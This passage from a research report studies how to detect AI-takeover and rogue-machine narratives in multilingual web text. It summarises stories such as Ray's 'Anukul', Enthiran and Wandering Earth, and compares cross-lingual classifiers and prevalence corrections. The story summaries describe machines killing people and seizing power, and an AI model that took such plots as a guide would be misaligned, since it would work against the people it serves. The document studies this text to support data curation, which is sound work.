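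The story of the computer in the *Wandering Earth* films is clearly a takeover narrative, but a classifier may still have trouble with the vocabulary. The computer's official name is 550W, which reads as "MOSS" upside down, and a Chinese fan essay may use only the number. In Liu Cixin's original novella, the rebels are people who think the government has lied about the sun, so a classifier would have to separate pages about the book from pages about the films, although both share a title and a plot about moving the Earth.

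### Servants and suitors in South Asia

Robots in South Asian fiction often work in the home, and their rebellions can look like quarrels between a master and a servant. In "Anukul", by the Bengali writer Satyajit Ray, a man hires a robot servant on the condition that nobody hits it. His uncle slaps the robot for correcting him, and the robot kills him with an electric shock. The owner inherits a fortune from the uncle. This is a rogue-machine story because the robot turns on a person who used it, but Ray tells it as a comedy of manners about how people treat servants, and much of the text is ordinary household conversation.

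Ray's earlier robot, Robu, rescues its inventor from another robot. Upamanyu Pablo Mukherjee's chapter in *Imagining AI* names Robu in its title. A detector that gives each document only one label can't record that one robot is dangerous and the other is the hero.

The Tamil film *Enthiran* (2010) has the most familiar plot. A scientist builds a robot called Chitti that looks like him. After he gives it emotions, it falls in love with his fiancée. When it ruins a demonstration for the army, he chops it up and throws it away. A rival rebuilds it with a chip that makes it destructive, and Chitti kills the rival, makes an army of copies of itself and kidnaps the fiancée. The rebellion is partly about a creator's guilt, because the scientist gave Chitti feelings it never asked for, which made it suffer, and discarded it when they became inconvenient.

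A classifier trained on English would probably recognise a full plot summary of *Enthiran*, but many pages that mention the film are likely to be about its songs, its ticket sales or its star, Rajinikanth. The film also circulated as *Robo* in Telugu and *Robot* in Hindi, and a search for the Hindi title would also return pages about other robots.

### Tools, automata and distant workers in Latin America

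The oldest story of this kind in the Americas comes from the *Popol Vuh*, a sacred book of the K'iche' Maya of Guatemala. The gods make people out of wood, but the wooden people have no understanding and forget their creators, so the gods destroy them. During the destruction, the people's cooking pots, griddles and grinding stones complain of years of being burned and scraped, and attack their owners along with the dogs and turkeys. Moche artists in Peru painted a similar revolt of objects more than a thousand years ago.

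Later writers in the region have used machines for political satire. In the Argentine writer Eduardo Holmberg's *Horacio Kalibang o los autómatas* (1879), an inventor makes automata so lifelike that nobody can tell how many have already entered society, including public life. In the Chilean novelist Jorge Baradit's *Synco* (2008), the 1973 coup fails and the computer network that Salvador Allende's government had begun becomes the basis of a powerful state. Both stories are about hidden control, and neither plot depends on a machine suddenly declaring war.

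In the Mexican-American film *Sleep Dealer* (2008), workers in Tijuana plug themselves into a network to operate robots on building sites in the United States. One man pilots a military drone to destroy a company dam that has taken a village's water. The rebels are human and oppose an economy that uses foreign workers' labour without letting them into the country. A detector could still mistake the film for a machine-rebellion story, because it has robots, cables in human bodies and an armed drone that destroys the property of the people it was supposed to protect.

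*Imagining AI* includes chapters on Chilean science fiction and on resistance to algorithmic racism in Brazilian Afrofuturism. Stories about biased software that serves a powerful company would count as AI-risk text if the harm is serious, but they are not about a machine gaining power for itself. A classifier trained to find only disobedient machines would miss them.

### Does Japan imagine friendly robots?

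People often say that the Japanese imagine robots as friends and people in the West imagine them as enemies. If this were true of web text, Japanese might be a good source for a control corpus. The best-known examples of friendly robots are the robot child in Osamu Tezuka's *Astro Boy* (from 1952), called Atom in Japanese, and Doraemon (from 1969), a robot cat who helps a schoolboy with gadgets from the future. Kasahara, a computer scientist at Waseda University, cited both at the Global AI Narratives event in Tokyo when he described robots in Japan as friends who live with people and help them.

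*The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* summarises the researcher Danit Gal's argument that Japan sees robots as partners more than tools. It also mentions several stories about robot love interests, including *Absolute Boyfriend*. Dihal and colleagues say that Japanese stories tend to be much less concerned with robot rebellion than Western ones. An online survey by Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues found that people in the UK felt more negative about humanoid robots than people in Japan.

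Explanations for the difference usually involve religion or history. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) describes the theory that Shinto, which recognises spirits in all kinds of things, makes it easier to accept a machine as a companion. An essay from the MIT Media Lab, *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not*, suggests that Western fears of robots grew out of slave owners' fear of being overthrown. *Cultural differences in people's reactions and applications of robots* adds exposure to machines as a third possible explanation. These explanations are plausible, but they all depend on the difference being real.

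Several scholars think the image of Japan as naturally robot-loving is mostly a stereotype. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson argues that government and corporate messages have shaped it, and Selma Šabanović has shown that robotics researchers help to construct it. *Global AI Ethics* reports that most Japanese families are rather unwilling to let robots look after elderly relatives, and cites this as a reason to doubt the ideal of happy coexistence. However, a family can love fictional robots such as Doraemon and still prefer human care for a relative.

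MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho compared attitudes towards robots among university staff in Japan and the United States in 2008. Japanese staff reported slightly warmer feelings towards robots, and American staff reported a slightly stronger preference for people. On implicit tests, which measure how quickly people link two ideas, the two groups showed almost no difference in how pleasant they found robots, and both had more pleasant associations with humans. Both groups also linked weapons more strongly with robots than with people, though the gap was larger among the Americans. University staff may not be typical of either country, but the results don't suggest that the two countries have opposite views of robots.

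More recent surveys cover AI, and their results seem to weaken the claim. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* discusses Ipsos polling of over 23,000 adults in 32 countries, including about 1,000 in Japan, and describes Japanese opinion as strikingly pessimistic. This pessimism could reflect worries about jobs or fake images, so it isn't evidence that Japanese people expect a machine revolt. It does suggest that we can infer little about people's opinions of chatbots from their affection for fictional robots. Opinion also varies within East Asia. In *Uncanny Valets*, Rees mentions a 2018 survey in which 65% of Chinese respondents expected robots and AI to improve job opportunities.

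None of these surveys counts stories. The nearest thing to a count comes from Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, who asked experts from a Japanese association of science-fiction writers to choose important fictional AIs. The experts chose 115, of which 55 first appeared in Japan and 52 in the United States. The researchers scored each machine on several qualities, including friendliness to humans, on a scale from 0 to 1, and sorted the machines into four types:

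| Type | Machines | Average friendliness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like characters | 46 | 0.84 | Atom |
| Buddies, such as intelligent vehicles | 26 | 0.56 | HAL 9000 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | 0.82 | Skynet |
| Simple machines | 18 | 0.58 | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" |

The average friendliness score for the whole list is about 0.73, so these experts' choices lean towards friendly machines, even though nearly half are from the United States. The differences between types were not statistically significant. Osawa and colleagues give the scores by type rather than by country, so the table can't show whether Japanese machines are friendlier than American ones.

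The list also can't show how common each type is. The experts looked for variety, and when several machines were alike they kept only the original. A hundred imitations of Skynet would add nothing to the list, but each would count in a web crawl. *Human-AI Relationships in Fiction*, a more recent study from the University of Tsukuba, describes AI characters as tools, supporters, companions and sometimes equal partners. It also classifies roles without counting how often each appears.

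Tezuka's work and the *Doraemon* series also include stories of hostile machines. In Tezuka's *Metropolis* (1949), an artificial person learns the truth about its origins and leads a robot revolt. In the "Future" volume of his *Phoenix*, people let computers govern their cities, and a quarrel between two of the computers ends in nuclear war. In the film *Doraemon: Nobita and the Steel Troops* (1986), robots from another planet have freed their own robot slaves and come to Earth to enslave humans instead. A developer who accepted the friendly-robot claim and kept every page about *Doraemon* in a control corpus would also keep a fairly complete children's story about a machine takeover.

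### Hard cases for the definition

These stories test the definitions of takeover and rogue-machine narratives. A workable rule is that the rebel must be something people made by technical means, and it must control at least part of its own behaviour. Applied to the hardest cases, the rule gives these answers:

| Case | AI-takeover narrative? | Rogue-machine narrative? |
|---|---|---|
| The workers of *R.U.R.* | Yes | Yes |
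| The household tools of the *Popol Vuh* | No | No |
| The golem legend | No | No |
| A benevolent ruling computer | Yes, if people can't refuse its rule | Only if it turns on someone |
| A robot that disobeys to save people | No | No |
| Dneprov's crabs | No | Yes |

*R.U.R.* should be included because a factory makes its workers to order and sells them as equipment, even though they arguably aren't machines. Stepney (2020) points out that people would now call them androids, since they consist of living matter, although their inventor organised it in a way that doesn't occur in nature. Whatever the robots are made of, a model trained on the play will learn that robots kill their owners. The play also gave robots their name. Including it means including *Frankenstein* too, because Frankenstein makes his creature by something like science. Anyone who finds that absurd could also require that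 the maker built the creature to do a job.

The tools in the *Popol Vuh* have jobs and turn on their users. But a grinding stone isn't a machine that controls its own behaviour, and the tools speak only because the gods are destroying the wooden people. The animals make the same complaints, which suggests that the story is about ingratitude more than technology. An essay that compares the grinding stones to modern AI would count as AI-risk text if it warned of serious harm.

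The golem is harder to classify. In the best-known version, a rabbi in Prague brings a clay figure to life with a holy name, and it runs wild when he forgets to remove the name before the Sabbath. Osawa and colleagues link such stories to the fear of uncontrollable machines, and the golem clearly resembles one, since it follows instructions and someone fails to deactivate it. The rule excludes it because the rabbi uses sacred power rather than technology. This is partly for convenience, since including golems would also bring in enchanted brooms and much of world folklore. For a control corpus, however, it would be sensible to test a stricter version that also removes golem stories, because a model could learn much the same lesson from them.

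Stories about benevolent AI rulers are hard to classify because the definition depends on what people want. In Han Song's novel *Red Star Over America* (2000), China becomes a superpower by submitting to Amando, an AI that, in Nummi's account, plans everyone's life and tries to make them happy. The novel can still belong in the class, since people can be happy under a ruler they never agreed to. It would be about delegation if citizens had chosen Amando and could dismiss it, but planning every life in advance leaves little room for that. The novel therefore belongs in the class, preferably with a separate label for benevolent rule, so that researchers studying frightening stories can exclude those that some readers find hopeful.

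A takeover story needs more than a disobedient machine. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, as Osawa and colleagues set them out, put protecting people above obeying them, so a robot that ignores an order to leave a drowning man is working as designed. It becomes a takeover story if the robot decides that people can't be trusted with decisions and starts to make all of them. MOSS does this in *The Wandering Earth 2*, but in the first film it says it is following orders, and the astronaut who tries to save the Earth is the one who disobeys. A detector that looks for disobedience would flag the astronaut instead of MOSS.

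Dneprov's crab attacks Cookling, its maker, because it has found metal in his mouth and is pursuing a goal he gave it. Like the robot arm that killed a technician, it intends no harm, but the arm would have made the same movement in an empty cage. Safety researchers worry about failures like the crab's, so the story should count even though the crab is far too simple to want power.

Labellers will still disagree about some of these cases, so they should agree on the rule before they start and record which hard case a document resembles. Someone with a different definition can then redo the count without rereading everything.

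### Famous stories and ordinary web pages

American films probably take up more space in Polish and Arabic crawls than the local stories a reader of *Imagining AI* might expect, such as Lem's fiction in Polish and the brass automata of the *1001 Nights* in Arabic. Dihal and colleagues say that in the Middle East and North Africa, Western films and series such as *The Terminator* and *Star Trek* dominate over local productions, which have less money. Japanese animation is another large import there. The publisher's description of *Imagining AI* says that Hollywood dominates perceptions of AI in the English-speaking West and beyond, but neither source measures this dominance in web text.

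Imported and local stories are hard to separate. The Egyptian series *Al Nihaya* ("The End") borrows heavily from *Blade Runner*, *Terminator* and *Star Wars*, but it is set in Jerusalem after Arab states have liberated the city and the United States has broken apart. The Egyptian Society for Science Fiction publishes work on AI revolting against humanity, among other themes. Counting only stories without foreign influences would leave out much of what Arabic writers have produced, so it makes more sense to record each text's author, language and plot source separately.

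Test sets can easily repeat the bias towards English. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses science fiction to test and improve robot behaviour, lists more than 700 works, many of them by writers such as Asimov, Iain Banks, Philip K. Dick and Ursula Le Guin. A developer who translated summaries of books like these into Hindi could get good test results without showing the detector a story about a robot servant who objects to being slapped. Searching for "AI" would also miss many older works because they predate the term, as Osawa and colleagues found when making their list.

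Local classics are only a partial solution, because a crawl contains relatively few complete novels. Most novels are under copyright, and many exist online only as scans or pirated copies. A crawl is more likely to contain shop descriptions, reviews, school essays and plot summaries. A page about *R.U.R.* may be a Czech pupil's homework, and a page about *The Wandering Earth 2* may be an argument in the comments over whether MOSS was right. These texts are short, leave out most of the plot and use names without explaining them.

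Amateur fiction may matter more than any of the famous works. Large websites in Chinese, Japanese and Russian publish serial novels and fan fiction by huge numbers of unpaid or barely paid writers, and some run to millions of words. In a popular kind of Chinese web novel, a voice called the System (系统) attaches itself to the hero's mind, sets compulsory tasks and punishes failure, sometimes with death. Some writers describe the System as an advanced AI, some make it a god, and others never explain it.

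Under the rule above, a story counts as a takeover narrative if people built the System and it forces the hero to obey, but not if the System is divine. A labeller may have to read dozens of chapters to find out which it is. A keyword can't find these stories reliably, because 系统 is also the ordinary Chinese word for any system, including the digestive system. Whether this genre is counted could change the Chinese total more than all the novels in the scholarly literature, provided that the crawl reached the websites. Some sites block crawlers. Others put later chapters behind a payment page, so the crawl includes the opening, where the hero accepts the System, but not the ending, where he may rebel against it.

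## Do classifiers trained on English recognise the same content in other languages?

No paper found by October 2026 tests an AI-takeover classifier in more than one language, so it is unknown whether a model trained on English examples would recognise Satyajit Ray's Bengali story about a murderous robot servant, or even a plot summary of *The Terminator* in Thai. The available evidence comes from classifiers for other kinds of text, such as hate speech, educational web pages, tweets about hydrogen energy and news about protests.

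The closest work on AI itself classifies harms reported in news articles. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), GPT-4o assigned each harm to one of seven types, including failures of AI safety, with an average F1 score of 0.90 across the types on 300 hand-labelled examples. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) used a finer scheme with a category for existential risks. The F1 score was 0.84 for that category, which contained only 38 of the 1,060 labelled examples, and 0.50 for AI governance risks. So a model can often identify the kind of AI harm a short summary describes. Finding such text in a crawl is harder because almost every page is about something else.

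### Four ways to reuse English labels

Suppose a developer has several thousand English documents, labelled by whether they contain a takeover narrative, and wants to search Japanese pages.

The easiest option is to apply an English-trained classifier directly. This requires a multilingual encoder, a model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, whatever their language. The developer trains a small network to separate the vectors of English takeover narratives from those of other English documents, then gives it the vectors of Japanese pages. This is called zero-shot transfer because the classifier has seen no labelled Japanese examples. The method needs no translation or new labels, but it fails if Japanese takeover stories have vectors unlike those of English ones, and the developer may not notice without labelled Japanese pages to test on.

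Another option is to translate the Japanese pages into English and run the English classifier on the translations. The classifier then runs on text in the language it was trained on, but it can't use anything lost in translation. For example, a German column that compares AI developers to Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice may be translated as a remark about summoning spirits, which an English classifier could label as a ghost story.

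Translation is also expensive. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter language model to translate about 5 million web documents into English, which took roughly 750 hours on H100 graphics processors. Their sample was 0.1% of the text in FineWeb2's 100 largest languages. Translating all of that text at the same rate would take 750,000 hours, over twenty times the computation they used to train all the language models in their study. It would cost about $1.5 million at a rental price of $2 an hour.

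The developer can instead translate the labelled English examples into Japanese and train a Japanese classifier on them. Translating a few thousand documents costs very little, and the classifier can then process Japanese pages directly. However, its training stories are still English stories translated into Japanese, so it may learn to recognise *The Terminator* in Japanese without being trained on any story by a Japanese writer.

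Finally, the developer can prompt a multilingual language model to judge each page. This needs few or no labelled examples for training, though the developer still needs some to check the answers. Running the model over billions of pages is very expensive, and the results depend on the definition in the prompt and how well the model understands the language.

In their study of hydrogen tweets, Uniyal and colleagues tested direct transfer alongside the two translation approaches. They also trained one multilingual encoder on the English examples and all their translations together. For each language they tested on 750 tweets that people had written in it, rather than on translations:

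| Approach | Japanese accuracy | Korean accuracy | Hindi accuracy | Share of all Japanese tweets marked relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-trained encoder applied directly | 50% | 51% | 54% | 0.4% |
| Tweets translated into English | 80% | 86% | 91% | 16.2% |
| Examples translated, one classifier per language | 76% | 91% | 78% | 20.5% |
| Examples translated, one encoder for all languages | 78% | 84% | 82% | 21.5% |

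The classifier was built on mBERT, an early multilingual model from Google that covers 104 languages. It judged 97% of English tweets correctly, so it had learned the task. In Japanese its accuracy was 50%, and the last column shows that it was rejecting almost every tweet rather than guessing at random. If half of the test tweets were relevant, as the F1 scores suggest, rejecting every tweet would also give an accuracy of 50%.

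On a crawl, high accuracy could hide the same failure. If one page in 500 contained a takeover narrative, a classifier that marked nothing would be right on 99.8% of pages. A developer therefore has to measure recall separately in each language.

Direct transfer may have failed so badly for several reasons. mBERT is old, and training the whole encoder on English tweets may have weakened its links between languages. Uniyal and colleagues also reported final yes-or-no labels rather than the scores behind them, so the encoder may still have scored relevant Japanese tweets higher than irrelevant ones, with nearly all the scores below the cut-off.

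### Filters for educational web pages

Newer encoders have done much better at a related task, finding the well-written, informative pages that developers want to train on. Developers have good English classifiers for this, and several groups have extended them to other languages.

Sabolčec and colleagues used translation only to produce training data. They translated 5 million web pages into English, rather than English pages into other languages, partly because they wanted to train on what people actually publish in each language. Two existing English classifiers scored the translations, one of them rating educational value from 0 to 5. The researchers then trained a small network to predict these scores from the vectors of the original pages. The network can score a Turkish page without translating it.

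The network was tested by training language models on the 10% of pages it scored highest in each language. At 1 billion parameters, a model trained on pages selected for educational value averaged 41.4% on standard tests, compared with 38.5% for one trained on pages without this selection. A model trained on pages chosen by a competing filter, which had learned from good text in many languages, reached 41.2%. A version of the network trained only on English pages also gave competitive results at this size, a fairly clear success for zero-shot transfer to other languages.

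On a test of cultural knowledge, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the English-only filter's selections scored 0.593, compared with 0.616 when the filter was trained on all the languages. This could mean that an English-trained filter discards useful local material, but the evidence is weak. The English-only filter led to slightly better results on questions about Japan, and the scores for individual countries seem to be based on only a few dozen questions each. The models had also trained on 9.5 trillion tokens before the researchers changed the data for the last 63 billion, so the filter had little chance to make a large difference.

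Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, started with prompted language models instead. People rated the educational value of 511 English documents, which the researchers machine-translated into 35 European languages. They then prompted language models in English to rate the translations. Most models performed about equally well across languages, but the smallest, with 3 billion parameters, did much worse than the rest.

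The three best models rated 14 million web documents, and the researchers trained small networks to imitate their ratings. The small networks ranked the test documents slightly better than the large models did, though they were weaker in Irish, Maltese and Basque. They had no training examples in Arabic, Thai or Chinese but performed about as well in those languages as in the European ones.

Scoring a crawl this way also takes roughly a hundredth of the time needed to translate it. The finished system processes about 11,000 documents a minute on one A100, an older graphics processor, so it could score 5 billion documents in about 7,600 hours. Computing the vectors takes most of that time, so a developer could add a takeover classifier to an existing quality filter with very little extra computation.

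Transfer can also work between languages that aren't closely related. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and used it to rank French pages. They compared its ranking with that of a French-trained classifier, using a measure that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The Nordic classifier scored 0.88, almost the same as the 0.89 for a classifier trained on French and five related languages.

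A language model trained on the French pages selected by the Nordic classifier scored slightly higher than one trained on the French classifier's selection, at 41.5% compared with 40.9%. The difference could easily be noise, since Turki and colleagues found that changing the random sample used to train a classifier could shift French results by 0.8 points. More puzzlingly, a classifier trained on Spanish, Italian and other relatives of French, but not on French itself, agreed less well with the French ranking than the Nordic classifier did, at 0.71. The researchers suggest that grammar from the related languages interfered. But they also trained this classifier on a different collection of good examples from the French and Nordic ones, which could explain much of the gap.

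They also warn that the classifiers may have learned formatting. Many of the good examples came from Wikipedia or question-and-answer collections, while the bad examples were random web pages. An encyclopedia article has a recognisable layout in both Danish and French, so a classifier could work well in both languages while using little of the text's meaning. A quality filter that relies on layout may still select useful pages, but a takeover detector needs more than layout, because a story in which the computer seizes power has the same layout as one in which it doesn't.

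### When scores fall but the ranking holds

Even when a classifier ranks pages well in a new language, its scores can shift. Sabolčec and colleagues gave their network encyclopedia-style articles and ordinary web pages in languages missing from its training data. It still scored the articles higher, but all the scores were lower than in the languages it had trained on. The Nordic classifier showed a more extreme shift. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, but a French page needed only 0.027 to be in the top tenth.

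A developer who sets one threshold for every language will then miss documents. Suppose an English-trained detector marks every page that scores at least 0.5, and that its scores on Basque versions of the same pages are 40% lower:

| Document | English score | Basque score |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover story A | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Takeover story B | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Takeover story C | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Takeover story D | 0.70 | 0.42 |
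| Takeover story E | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Review of a robot vacuum cleaner | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Report of a factory accident | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The detector marks all five stories in English but only two in Basque, so its recall falls from 100% to 40%. It still ranks the documents in the same order, and a Basque threshold of 0.3 would catch all five stories without any false alarms. A developer who checked only the marked Basque pages would find both correct and might conclude that the detector was working well.

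Ali and colleagues avoided this problem by using percentiles. Their small networks had learned from three different language models and gave documents quite different scores, but ranked them in much the same order. The researchers therefore kept a fixed share of the pages in each language, such as the top 30%, instead of every page above a fixed score. Language models trained on these pages did about 7% better than models trained on pages that FineWeb2's own rules had selected, even though the stricter filter kept 16% fewer tokens.

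Percentiles suit quality filtering, where the developer chooses how much text to keep, but not a search for takeover narratives, where the developer is trying to find out how much there is. Suppose one English page in 500 contains a takeover narrative, but only one Basque page in 5,000 does. If a detector marked the top 0.2% of pages in each language, at least nine in ten of the marked Basque pages would be false positives. Marking the same share in both languages would also hide the difference that might make Basque useful as a control corpus.

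The threshold for each language therefore has to come from labelled pages in that language. The developer also needs to label pages that score well below the expected threshold, since the missing stories will be among them. (Correcting a count for the errors that remain is a separate statistical problem.)

### Why hate-speech detectors travel badly

Research on hate speech gives more reason for pessimism. Debora Nozza's *Exposing the Limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection* (2021) showed that classifiers trained on other languages misclassified everyday Italian and Spanish swearing as hatred of women. An Italian who drops a plate may shout a rude word for a prostitute without insulting anyone, but a classifier trained without Italian examples is unlikely to learn this. A year later, Multilingual HateCheck tested classifiers on short posts in ten languages, including posts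 that quote hateful statements to condemn them, and also found serious weaknesses in transfer between languages.

Both studies used encoders rather than current language models, which know far more slang. The problem remains, however, because some meanings depend on local use. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "banana", an insult in South-East Asia for people of Asian descent accused of adopting Western values. Another example is a vulgar Chinese word that can also praise someone's talent. Literal translation loses both the insult and the praise.

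*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety systems designed around English miss harm expressed through local idioms and flag harmless text that resembles a harmful pattern in English. The paper cites earlier studies in which detectors trained on dominant languages lost 25% or more of their performance in other languages. It also cites recent work in which harmful-content detection got substantially worse across 50 dialects of English, so an English takeover detector might also have trouble with Nigerian or Indian English.

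Lucas and colleagues base their argument on a review of other people's studies, and many of the failures they describe are chatbots producing harmful text rather than detectors missing it. Of the 207 safety studies they examined, only 18 meaningfully evaluated languages with little digital text.

Similar versions of both errors could occur with AI-risk text. A classifier trained on English might treat the Hebrew saying about the golem as folklore even in an essay about AI, and might flag a television listing for *The Adventures of Elektronik*.

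An average across languages can hide such failures. Yong and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that averaged 69 out of 100 for the harmlessness of its responses across ten languages but scored only 18 in Bengali. Developers who test a takeover detector in thirty languages should therefore report the worst result as well as the average.

### Subjects transfer more easily than plots

Some AI-risk text resembles the successful cases, and some resembles the failures. Safety research and news about AI risk should be the easiest to find, because writers in most languages discuss the same companies, systems and warnings and borrow much of the vocabulary from English. This makes the task similar to finding tweets about hydrogen energy.

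*Challenges and Applications of Automated Extraction of Socio-political Events from Text* (2021) reports another encouraging example, from a competition to find news about protests in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi. The organisers provided no Hindi training data, but the best systems still had F1 scores between 0.77 and 0.93 in every language when classifying documents, classifying sentences and grouping sentences about the same event. The best entries combined training data from several languages, so this is stronger evidence for multilingual training than for training on English alone. Articles about protests also tend to mention crowds, police and demands in any country, which may make them easier to recognise across languages.

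The classifier should also recognise summaries of well-known films fairly well in other languages. A Korean summary of *The Terminator* describes the same events as an English one, and the encoder has probably seen many pages about the film in both languages. The classifier may still confuse summaries with cinema listings or reviews, but it would probably make that mistake in English too.

Content is harder to recognise when it is defined by a plot rather than a subject. Fraile-Hernández, Peñas and Giedemann (2026), in *Zero-shot narrative detection in social messaging*, illustrate the difference with a tax cut that one writer presents as help for ordinary families and another as a gift to the rich. Two articles about a hospital's AI system could differ in the same way, with one describing faster diagnosis and the other how doctors gradually lost the power to overrule the system.

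An encoder may place a story in which robots overthrow their owners close to one in which people overthrow a robot king, because the two share most of their characters, events and vocabulary. To tell them apart, the classifier has to learn who gains power over whom, and a single vector may not preserve that information reliably, even in English.

Training on near misses could help. Turki and colleagues trained a quality classifier on random bad examples, then trained another using pages that the first had ranked between the middle and the top quarter, which were fluent but not very informative. This improved results in French and Spanish, but the gains were small and some may be due to chance. For a takeover detector, the near misses would include stories about loyal robots or failed rebellions, and language columns on the origin of the word "robot". They should also include local examples,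 such as Chinese crime reports that use the same name as Skynet.

A hateful post may depend on a single word, but a novel about a machine revolt contains many clues, so a classifier can miss several and still label it correctly. The extra clues don't help if the classifier reads only the beginning. XLM-RoBERTa, one of the encoders in these studies, accepts about 500 tokens at a time, so it would miss a rebellion in chapter 30 unless the developer split the book into pieces and scored each one.

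Local fiction without familiar AI vocabulary is probably the hardest for an English-trained classifier to recognise. Anatoly Dneprov's story about self-copying metal crabs has little in common with English stories about computers, even in a perfect translation. Allegories, jokes and proverbs about disobedient servants pose a problem more like detecting hate speech, because readers need to know how people use an expression before they can tell whether it refers to AI. An English-trained classifier could therefore do well on Russian news but badly on Russian science fiction.

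Large language models may be better than small classifiers at these harder cases, since they contain more information about local stories and can apply a definition. Fraile-Hernández and colleagues tested this on English news articles and on English and Spanish tweets from Chinese, Russian, European Union and American diplomats. They asked models which political narratives each text supported. Human-written descriptions of the narratives worked better than titles alone or model-written descriptions. Majority voting across several answers also helped, and larger models were less sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

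Adding a few examples to the prompt often made the results worse. For takeover narratives, this suggests starting with a careful definition that covers cases such as golems and benevolent rulers, then checking whether examples improve the results. English examples could also bias the model towards Hollywood plots. But the political narratives in the study were claims about countries and policies, so good results on them don't guarantee that a model can follow the plot of a novel.

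### Why translated test sets are too easy

Ali and colleagues tested how well their filters ranked documents on pages machine-translated from English. They list this as a limitation and explain that labelling documents separately in 35 languages wasn't feasible. A similar test set for takeover stories would be easy to make, but it would probably overstate how well a detector transfers to other languages.

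The main problem with a translated test is its choice of stories. An English test translated into Bengali would leave out Bengali stories such as "Anukul", so it would measure whether the detector can recognise English stories in Bengali, which is easier than recognising stories originally written in Bengali.

Suppose 60% of the takeover narratives on Bengali pages retell imported plots and 40% tell local ones. If the detector catches 90% of the imported plots and 40% of the local ones, its true recall is 70%, but its recall on the translated test would be about 90%. These figures are invented, but the translated test overestimates recall whenever local stories are harder to recognise.

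The language of a machine-translated test is also too easy. Machine translations often follow the original's sentence structure and use the most literal words, which may keep their vectors closer to those of the English text. The test is even less realistic for a developer who translates pages into English before classifying them. An English story translated into Bengali and back often comes out almost unchanged, while a story originally written in Bengali is being translated for the first time and may change more. Much of the web is translated text, so performance on it is still worth measuring, but it should be reported separately.

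A translated test will also make the detector's precision look too high. Its harmless pages, such as reviews of vacuum cleaners and articles about industrial robots, come from English, so it leaves out the harmless pages that cause false alarms in a particular language.

Other kinds of artificial text can have similar problems. Some of Sabolčec and colleagues' evidence for transfer comes from encyclopedia articles that a language model wrote in eight languages from the same list of titles. Distinguishing such an article from an average web page is much easier than distinguishing one robot story from another.

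The hydrogen study used original tweets, which may partly explain why its direct-transfer results look so much worse than the quality filters' results. The two kinds of study also used different encoders and addressed different questions, so comparing them can't show how much the test sets matter. A better experiment would test one detector on both translated and original stories in the same language.

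*StoryDB* (2021), a collection of story plots in 42 languages, is a useful model for such an experiment. It has a median of 2,772 stories per language, and more than 20 languages have at least 3,000. The paper reports tests of classifiers that assign tags to plots, both on the full collection and on only the plots that appear in every language. If a takeover detector did well on the shared plots but badly on the rest, the likely cause would be differences between the stories. If it did badly on both, the cause would more likely be the language.

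### Finding enough original examples

A practical detector could be modelled on the quality filters. A large language model could label original pages in many languages using a written definition, and a small network could learn from those labels. Speakers of each language would then check a sample and help set the threshold. This avoids translating the whole crawl, and the network learns from text that people wrote in each language.

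Training a multilingual filter is harder for takeover narratives than for educational pages because takeover narratives are rarer. Ali and colleagues found that 500,000 documents, spread evenly over 35 languages, were enough to train their filter, or about 14,300 per language. If one page in 500 contained a takeover narrative, a random sample of that size would include about 29 per language. If one in 10,000 did, the sample would include only one or two, which is far too few to learn from.

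Ali and colleagues had a milder version of the same problem. Few pages deserved the highest ratings, so they deliberately included more of them. To do the same for takeover narratives, the developer first has to find them. A local keyword list would supply many examples with little effort, but the training data might then include no story like Dneprov's. Some examples therefore have to come from native readers and fiction sites, and the developer should keep some of these out of training to test whether the detector can find plots that nobody had searched for.

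## How can the amount of such text be estimated and compared across languages?

Researchers want to estimate prevalence, the true share of documents in a crawl that contain takeover narratives. The number of pages a detector marks depends partly on how many such narratives the crawl contains and partly on the detector's mistakes, which differ between languages. To separate the two, researchers need to know the detector's recall and its specificity, the share of documents without takeover narratives that it correctly leaves unmarked.

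### Why raw counts mislead

In this invented example, each corpus has a million documents and a prevalence of 0.1%, so both contain exactly 1,000 takeover narratives:

| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover narratives | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recall | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Specificity | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Narratives marked | 950 | 500 |
| Other documents marked | 4,995 | 999 |
| Total marked | 5,945 | 1,499 |

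False alarms account for about 90% of the gap between the totals, which make the English corpus appear to have four times as many takeover narratives. The difference in recall explains little of the gap. Even a specificity of 0.995 means marking one in every 200 unrelated documents, and there are 999 unrelated documents for every narrative.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of posts to estimate how much of what people view breaks the site's rules. If the true share is 0.1% and the model wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest, about half of what it marks is a false alarm. The team therefore writes its prompts mainly to avoid false alarms, as long as recall stays acceptable. Filters such as the English keyword list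 are instead designed to catch more of the relevant text, even if they produce more false alarms.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A researcher who knows a detector's recall and specificity can work back from the share it marks to the true prevalence. The marked share is the sum of correct marks and false alarms:

marked share = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

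true prevalence = (marked share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For the two corpora above, it gives:

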